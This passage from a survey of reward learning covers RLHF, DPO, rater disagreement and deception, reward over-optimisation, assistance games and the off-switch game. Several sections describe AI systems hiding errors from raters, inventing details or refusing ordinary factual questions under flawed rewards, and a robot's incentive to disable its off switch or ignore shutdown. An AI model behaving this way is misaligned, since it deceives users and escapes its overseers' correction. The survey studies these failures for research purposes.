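If the network scored the chosen clip 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scored it 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. A careless click on an obvious pair could badly distort training, since the loss is about 10 if the network scored the chosen clip 10 lower. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which caps the loss from any one comparison at about 3.

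Their system ran three processes at once: it trained the policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward model, collected people's comparisons between pairs of clips of the policy's recent behaviour, and refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Each clip lasted a second or two, and the contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

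Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The policy never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a standard program trained on the real score. An untrained program rarely overtakes a car by chance, so the score gave the standard program little to learn from, whereas the people comparing clips rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

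Christiano and colleagues also had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected comparisons only at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless identical rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from early play, and the policy had since reached situations that the early clips did not cover.

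### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language models. They took a pretrained model, trained it to copy human summaries of Reddit posts, and collected about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The reward model was a copy of the language model with an extra layer that puts out a single score. They then used reinforcement learning to raise that score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with:

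$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ is the summary, and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses $2.3\beta$ in reward. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so this is usually called the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep the model from settling on a single way of writing and to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

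The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and one scores 1 higher than the other. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, which is how often Bradley–Terry raters would choose it. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, it gives that answer 99.995 per cent of the time, even though the raters' preference is unchanged.

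People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced the preference by about 5 percentage points.

OpenAI turned the same recipe into a general assistant, InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

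1. The contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to copy them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. A reward model learned from these.
3. The model trained by reinforcement learning against the reward model, with the KL penalty, on 31,000 prompts without any labels.

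The contractors preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. The training made the model worse at some standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this decline by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last step.

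The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the pairwise loss and the KL penalty, but many developers now skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of that policy. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for some reward, that reward must be $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{start}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss lets developers train the language model directly on the comparisons. Sometimes another AI model judges the answers instead of a person.

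Developers also combine rewards from comparisons with rewards that need no judge. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) examined three openly published model series, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. In each, the developers first trained the model to copy demonstrations, then applied DPO, and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

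### One rule for many kinds of feedback

People reveal what they want in plenty of other ways, such as pushing a robot's arm aside or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one inference rule covers nearly all of them. Each is a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, and a *grounding* function $\psi$ translates every option into robot behaviour, since a reward can score behaviour but not a shove or a sentence. The person then chooses with softmax probabilities:

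$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

If one option could lead to several behaviours, the average reward takes the place of $r(\psi(c))$.

| What the person does | The options | The behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The behaviour in the clip |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way they could have done it | The demonstration itself |
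| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The planned movement, smoothly bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Standing still from then on, or carrying on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they might have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Praises or scolds | Praise or scolding | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

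Much of the information in a person's choice comes from the options they passed over. A robot could fully obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stand still. The formula compares the instruction with the alternatives, so it assigns a low probability to the person wanting the robot to stand still. Similarly, when someone hits the off switch, the robot can infer that what it was about to do was worse than doing nothing.

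An observer can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplication. After ten rides, eight of them on the flat road, the cyclist's observer thought a hill penalty of 3.39 was about seven times as probable as a penalty of 2. Suppose the observer then asks the cyclist to choose between the hilly road and a longer flat route of 16 minutes, and he picks the flat one. He would do that 60 per cent of the time if the penalty is 3.39, but only 27 per cent of the time if it is 2. His answer is therefore 2.2 times as likely under the higher penalty, and multiplying seven by 2.2 makes that penalty about 15 times as probable as the lower one.

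A robot can use the same calculation to decide which kind of feedback to ask for. Jeon and colleagues found in simulated environments that demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, when the robot knew little, and that comparisons became more useful later for refining what it had learned. InstructGPT's training also used demonstrations before comparisons, but its first step trained the model to copy the demonstrations without inferring a reward from them.

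### Assuming the wrong options

Someone who watches a demonstration sees what the person did but has to guess what else they could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when that guess is wrong. In their example, a shop stocks a flashy, expensive pack of peanuts and a plain, cheaper pack that contains more. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

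Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the flashy pack is worth 1 more to her than the plain one, or 1 less. The correct set contains only the flashy pack, which she would have bought under either hypothesis, so her purchases should leave the first hypothesis at 50 per cent. But if the robot uses the assumed set, which contains both packs, one purchase raises that hypothesis to 73 per cent and five raise it to 99 per cent, so more data makes the robot more confident but no more accurate.

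Freedman and colleagues then ran simulations on small grids in which a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available to them, and the robot inferred the reward while assuming the person had a different set of options. They measured the robot's regret, which is how much less reward it got than a robot that knew the real options. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so a wrong set often does no harm. The average was close to zero when both sets contained the best demonstration.

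One type of error was far worse, with an average regret of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. It occurred when the robot's set of demonstrations included a better one that the person could not give and left out some that the person could give. In one case, the person could take only two paths, both long and through lava, and chose the slightly better one. Every alternative in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

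Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, since a set that includes everything the person could do rules out this worst case. This would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot went wrong because its set was too large. In the simulations, the corresponding type of error had an average regret of 0.23. The simulations also used toy grids with randomly drawn options, so the ranking of the errors might not hold for real people.

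Comparisons largely avoid this problem with demonstrations because the researcher chooses both options and shows them to the rater. However, the rater may still misjudge what lies behind the options.

### Explicit rewards for language models

A language model's training usually begins by copying demonstrations, and researchers have recently tried to infer a reward from those demonstrations as well. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, introduced a method called PARED, which builds on Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation. PARED describes each answer by only eight features, including its length, its topics, and another AI model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier uses those features, their squares and their products to learn to tell the demonstrations from the language model's own answers. The reward is the logarithm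 of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. The language model trains on this reward with a KL penalty, and the classifier is regularly refitted to the model's latest answers. Because the features have names, a developer can see what the reward favours.

Despite the title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 rather than humans. It wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own reward. An AI judge then compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before training. The figures below show how often the judge preferred the trained model, excluding ties.

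| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Copying, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings alone | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

So the demonstrations contained information that copying had not captured. For Qwen, learning how the features combine in good answers also worked better than maximising the two ratings. For Gemma, maximising the ratings alone did better by 14 points, so it is unclear how much the inferred reward adds in general. Without the copying stage, PARED reached 72.1 per cent on Qwen, less than copying alone. Because there was only one AI judge, some of the gain may also reflect its bias towards certain styles.

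When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and then froze it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words). The classifier's weights showed that it had learned to favour longer answers, so the model could raise its reward by writing more. By the end, the classifier usually scored the model's padded answers above the demonstrations, and the win rate was only 58.1 per cent. With regular refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7 per cent using a frozen classifier, but a developer has to know which feature to remove.

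In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the reward behind a model that had already been trained. They first trained several small language models, of up to 410 million parameters, to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Because they had chosen this reward, they could check any reward they recovered against it. They then gave 20,000 prompts to the models before and after training, treated each output from after training as preferred to the one from before, and fitted a reward to the pairs.

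Failure-aware IRL concentrates on the pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A second component of the reward learns only from these pairs, under a stricter requirement that the preferred text score clearly higher. A fresh model trained on the recovered reward produced toxic text about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained on a reward from standard IRL and 4 per cent for one trained on the true reward.

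Patel and colleagues proved that the stricter requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit. But a smaller set is better only if it still contains the true reward, and some of the near ties that the method separates are probably real ties. Their measurements suggest that this matters. In the version that needs no toxicity labels, the best recovered reward separated preferred from rejected texts better than standard maximum entropy IRL did (0.922 against 0.885, where 1 is perfect), but it was further from the true reward (a distance of 0.822 against 0.709). The paper's text describes this version as the closest to the true reward, but its table shows the opposite. Only the versions that used toxicity labels came closer, with a distance of 0.628 at best, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would often have no such labels.

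### When raters disagree

The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. In the summarisation project, the researchers themselves agreed only 73 per cent of the time. Disagreement between raters limits how accurate a reward model can be. If two raters agree 72.6 per cent of the time, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual rater's choice in at most about 84 per cent of cases. InstructGPT's reward models did so in 72.4 per cent.

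The formula also gives the same result for a hesitant group as for a divided one. Suppose that 73 per cent of raters always want short answers and 27 per cent always want long ones. Bradley–Terry training gives short answers a reward advantage of about 1, just as it would if every rater mildly preferred them and chose them 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that began with an even mix would then give short answers almost every time, and the raters who want long answers would almost never get them.

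The learned rewards do carry over to new raters. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6 per cent accuracy, less than 3 percentage points below their accuracy on the training groups. Contractors who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. But all the contractors came through the same hiring services, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, not to human values in general.

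When groups of people really do want different things, it is better to fit a separate reward for each group, as PARED did for adults and children. This requires knowing which groups matter and collecting enough data from each.

### When raters cannot see everything

A rater can only judge what they can see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees a log without errors doesn't know whether the assistant never tried to install anything or hid a failed installation, so they score the log by what they believe probably happened.

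Suppose that leaving the computer alone is worth 0 and a failure with a visible error is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5 because it is harder to repair. If the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a clean log hides a failure, the log is worth −0.5 to them. They will then prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 97 per cent of the time, whereas a rater who knew the facts would do so 27 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning on these judgments teaches the assistant to hide errors.

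In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the options are right but the grounding is wrong, because the rater chooses between beliefs about what happened and the algorithm treats the choice as one between the events themselves. Lang and colleagues proved that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that is best by the rater's judgment but not in fact must show at least one of two faults. One is *deceptive inflation*, making the results look better than they are, and doing so more often than the truly best policy would. The other is *overjustification*, doing worse at the actual task in order to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with needless detail.

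*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After training, more than 80 per cent of its answers received the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48 per cent. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the training also substantially increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

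Lang and colleagues propose modeling what the rater believes and correcting for it. Given how the rater interprets each log, an algorithm can sometimes recover the true reward from the same judgments, up to a constant that makes no difference. This improved the resulting policy in small experiments. In other cases, two quite different rewards would produce identical judgments, so more feedback cannot distinguish them. The method also requires an accurate account of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has for a real rater reading a log thousands of lines long. Stiennon and colleagues suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate, which addresses the cause of the problem by letting raters see more.

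### When training pushes a reward model too hard

Even if raters agreed and saw everything, a reward model would only approximate their judgment, and reinforcement learning trains the policy towards answers that score well, including those that score well by mistake. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training they got worse while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

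Under the formula for the best policy, if the reward model overrates an answer by 1, the odds of that answer rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the general result that the effect of such errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. The rise and fall in true reward also appears in the small, exactly solvable model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), where true reward climbs from 0.31 to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 as training pushes the flawed score higher.

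Wang and colleagues made the most detailed recent measurements, training language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters against reward models of the same size. As a stand-in for true quality, they used a "gold" score, the average of two larger reward models, which agreed with AI judges from another developer on about 86 per cent of pairs. By the end of training, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in the training score had no matching gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell, which they attribute to the KL penalty. In one run the unmatched share rose from 7 per cent after 50 steps to 39 per cent after 600, so nearly all of the later gain in the training score was unmatched.

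The models learned different behaviours from different reward models. Neither reward model distinguished true answers from false ones, but the one built on Qwen gave higher scores to confident detail. Models trained against it invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of questions about studies, towns and companies that do not exist, up from 83 and 95 per cent before training. The reward model built on Llama gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. Models trained against it stopped answering most ordinary factual questions (67 and 98 per cent), and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. Flattery did not increase with either reward model, although neither penalised it. Models seem to pick up faults that the reward model rewards more than faults it only fails to penalise.

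These models are small, and the gold score comes from a model that could share some of the same blind spots. Still, the pattern may extend to models that people use. Wang and colleagues found that the Qwen reward model gave the most unearned reward to headings, lists and other formatting, and that such formatting became more common at the DPO stage in all three open model series they examined.

The KL penalty is the oldest of the main countermeasures to overoptimization of the reward model, but it may do less than its wide use suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that at any given distance from the starting model, true quality was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. That result may depend on the training settings. Averaging several reward models helps when their errors differ, but models with the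 same pretraining tend to make the same errors.

The best way to limit over-optimisation is to keep updating the reward on the model's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues' standard method collected comparisons throughout training, and PARED refits its classifier. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the one before. DPO, which skips the reward model, deteriorates in a similar way when the trained model moves far from the starting model. Fresh comparisons can correct only the faults that raters notice. A rater who never looks up an invented study may well keep preferring it to an honest admission that the model cannot find one.

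## Assistance games, in which the machine stays uncertain about the goal

The methods described so far estimate a reward and then train or plan with it as if the estimate were the goal. In an assistance game, the machine learns about the reward while it acts. A person and a machine share an environment and collect the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The standard formulation comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016), and many researchers still call such a game cooperative IRL.

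### Two players, one reward

A cooperative IRL game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions, and a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The parameter $\theta$ stands for what the person wants. The game starts with a random draw of $\theta$ from a prior that both players know, and only the person sees the result. At each step both players act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, $\pi^H$ for the person and $\pi^R$ for the robot, with the highest expected return:

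$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

The robot's task is to maximise the person's reward without adopting it as its own. If it infers from a man's morning routine that he wants coffee, it should bring him a cup, not start wanting coffee itself. The game also drops ordinary IRL's assumption that the demonstrator acts like an expert working alone. Making coffee efficiently in front of a silent robot is a poor way to teach it. In the game, the person gets more reward when the robot understands her, so she has a reason to show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot has a reason to ask what a button does, without anyone having to program the teaching or the asking.

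Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$, which Bayesian IRL computes. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than a general cooperative game with private information, though it is still hard.

### Teaching instead of demonstrating

In the paper's example, a woman makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts out treating every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

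An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects expert behaviour would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an expected value of 0.25, and make 90 staples. Those are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

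The same trade is worthwhile for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, because 51 is then more than she would get from 92 staples or 92 paperclips. An expert would make one of each only at exactly 0.5. So when both sides play well, the demonstrator breaks the assumption that ordinary IRL relies on.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two kinds of demonstration on a grid where some areas carried a higher reward. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the time, the robot inferred the reward by maximum entropy IRL, and it then acted alone from a random starting point. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher chose a path $\tau$ to maximise

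$$\theta\cdot\phi(\tau) - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2,$$

which trades the reward along the path against the gap between its feature totals and those the robot would expect from someone with that $\theta$. In one example this path visited both of the good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the truth (p < 0.0001). Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately imperfect demonstrator. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and one that expects perfection predicts the same path for many different rewards, so the teacher cannot signal which is hers.

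No people took part in this test, and the simulated teacher knew how the robot learned. A robot can do better still if it also knows that it is being taught. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation needed to solve these games by an exponential factor. In its solutions to larger games, the person taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she received more reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identified a class of games in which this kind of reasoning identifies the goal in a single step. When several actions serve the task equally well, a robot that considers only the task cannot learn from which one the person picks, but a teacher can use the choice as a signal.

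### The off switch

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The same four researchers showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) how uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason. In the game, a robot with a plan can carry it out without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

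Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10 to her, and the robot gives the good outcome a probability $p$ of at least one half. Acting at once is worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ on average. If she knows whether the plan is good or bad, she will block a bad one, so proposing it first is worth $10p$ on average. At $p = 0.6$, the robot can expect 2 from acting at once and 6 from proposing the plan first.

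Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whichever kind of plan it is. Asking is then worth $10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e)$, and the gain from asking rather than acting is

$$10(p-e) - (20p-10) = 10(1-p-e).$$

| Robot's confidence in the plan | She never errs | She errs 10% of the time | She errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | −2 |
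| 99% | 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.9 |

The robot gains by asking the person at the switch only if she is less likely than it is to be wrong about the plan. The switch is useful to the robot because her decision carries information about the plan. Someone who pressed the switch at random would be wrong half the time, so asking them would never help.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. They also covered a person who makes mistakes. If the robot's estimate of the plan's value $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain over its next best option is

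$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows a plan worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decision depends strongly on how good the plan is. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

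A robot should not always defer to people. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the child switch it off. Designers also can't make a robot as unsure as possible for the sake of safety without making it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the person got the most value when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more plans to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a later version of the game and confirms that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

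### A machine that has finished learning

The gain from asking shrinks as the robot learns, and a robot can foresee this. In the example, with $p = 0.6$ and a person who errs 10 per cent of the time, asking is worth 5. If the robot could instead disable its switch, watch her until it knew for certain whether the plan was good, and then act only if it was, that would be worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game, and that with other sources the robot might have a reason to disable the switch first.

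Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the off-switch argument fails. In an exchange with Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, recorded in the blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), he argued that a machine would stop asking as soon as it expected no further useful evidence, even if it was still unsure. It would then maximise the average of the rewards it still considered possible. Because it could foresee reaching that point, it would protect itself in the meantime.

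Russell replied that "keep watching" is also a plan, which the machine should propose first unless it is certain that people would allow it. He added that the disaster requires a prior that gives the true reward zero probability. If the machine settled on a reward close enough to the truth to give people 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, he argued, they would still do far better than they could unaided. Yudkowsky answered that every learning rule anyone can currently write down would end far from what people want.

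Both positions are consistent with the arithmetic, so the dispute is about whether the robot can be trusted to learn what she wants. If it does, she gets 6 instead of 5 and has no reason to regret the missing switch. If it settles on the wrong answer, she needs the switch, but by then the robot has no reason to obey it.

### When the true reward is missing

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how a programming error can make a robot ignore orders. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10 per cent chance that a sign error has changed the −50 to +54 in the robot's calculations. A robot with the error is still uncertain about her preferences, but its calculations allow only 2 or 54 as the value of the risky action, so it takes that action whatever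 she orders. There is a 5 per cent chance that the robot has the error and the true value is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other cases are worth at most 2, so the overall expected value is negative and she would be better off without the robot.

Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it. If programmers instead hard-wire the robot to obey the command, the human can order the safe action, shut the robot down if it disobeys, and expect a payoff of 0.9. But this protection also fails if the robot can find a way to avoid the situations in which the command works.

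The off-switch theorems assume that the robot's probabilities are correct, and Carey concluded that they are no substitute for a working shutdown button. Giving some probability to every possible reward would avoid the problem in principle, but no computer could do the calculation. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the argument applies only to a machine already trying to serve a person's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure.

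### When there may be no reward to find

A harder objection is that $\theta$ may not exist. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so if Berlin was right, no such function can fully represent what a person values. The machine in an assistance game is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it still assumes that she has one. Spizzirri also argues that a machine's work changes the world in which people formed their values. For example, a person might approve everything an assistant does only because it has cultivated her trust, and a rule about consent written before such assistants existed would not cover this.

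*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends assistance games to people who leave some pairs of options unranked, although its analysis of shutdown uses a single utility function. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows the person's preferences to change between rounds. However, its guarantees require the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance, unaffected by what the assistant does, which excludes the case of cultivated trust.

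Spizzirri replies that a machine with incomplete rankings must still act. It can apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, but asking every time does not scale. This is a serious problem for a machine that runs a hospital but much less of one for the off switch, because someone who cannot rank mercy against justice may still be sure that she wants a particular plan stopped. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited, supervised tools, and leaves open whether anyone can build the alternative, a machine whose values keep developing through its interactions with people.

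### Attempts at larger games

Until recently, these debates concerned games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than $10^{400}$. An assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified Minecraft world of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the player can see the blueprint. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each wrong one.

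A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Most of its early attempts at building were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. Its neural network uses the history of play to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then plans with those predictions. With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best version of PPO, and cut the player's own building actions from 200 to 158.

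Training the assistant required a model of the player's behaviour, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. A model close to Boltzmann rationality predicted real players' actions badly and finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, whereas real people finished 25 per cent. Models cloned from 18 recorded sessions predicted actions well but built too slowly, apparently because their errors compounded. The best assistants were trained with models that combined cloning with planning.

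Real players rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to copy a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often removed the others like them. These results are good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large set of goals. They do not answer the objections above, because every player had a complete blueprint to follow and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The study also did not compare the assistant with one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to a game where most actions are single moves.

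Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined a version for chatbots, in which the actions are messages and the hidden goal is a written description of a task. One language model plays the user, and another judges whether the task was completed. The assistant's reward would depend on completing the task rather than on the user's impression, so it would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a similar game for deciding when to ask for clarification. Its assistant plans with a model of the user that differs from the simulated user in the tests, which makes the tests fairer than if the assistant could predict the user perfectly.

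Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated games. Over many rounds, the person and the machine together earn at least about 63 per cent ($1 - 1/e$) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and easier games may allow much better results. But the guarantee requires the person, as well as the machine, to follow a prescribed algorithm, which few users would do.

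### Russell's view in 2026

In October 2026, shortly after OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, Russell was interviewed for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called building machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what people want an unattainable goal. He regrets introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, and thinks it is a mistake to see alignment as something developers do once before leaving a system to run by itself.

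Assistance games assume that the machine doesn't know exactly what people want, so the headline is less of a retreat than it sounds. Russell also called for compulsory government certification of models before release, as with passenger aircraft, which he preferred to the slowdown that Anthropic's leaders had proposed. Certification would provide an outside check in case a machine's uncertainty about its goal turns out to be misplaced.

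## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Every method so far, including assistance games, narrows down the possible rewards by watching what a person does or chooses. A reward is *identifiable* if these observations single it out when the observer assumes the correct behavioural model, knows how the world works, and has watched long enough to know the exact probability of every choice. Even under these ideal conditions, more than one reward usually fits the data.

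A driver's choices don't contain enough information to determine her reward function. With 100 junctions and three possible turns at each, a reward function that scores every turn contains 300 numbers. The probabilities of the three turns at a junction add up to 1, so her behaviour supplies only two independent numbers per junction, or 200 in total, which leaves 100 free. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that for someone who chooses by the softmax rule, there is exactly one free number per state, which represents how good it is to be in that state. Her behaviour therefore shows which turn she prefers, but not how much of that preference is for the turn itself and how much is for where it leads.

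### Changes that leave behaviour the same

The simplest change to the rewards that can leave behaviour the same is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Someone who always takes the best action behaves exactly as before. A softmax chooser becomes more consistent if the number is greater than 1 and less consistent if it is smaller, so an observer who knows $\beta$ can detect the change.

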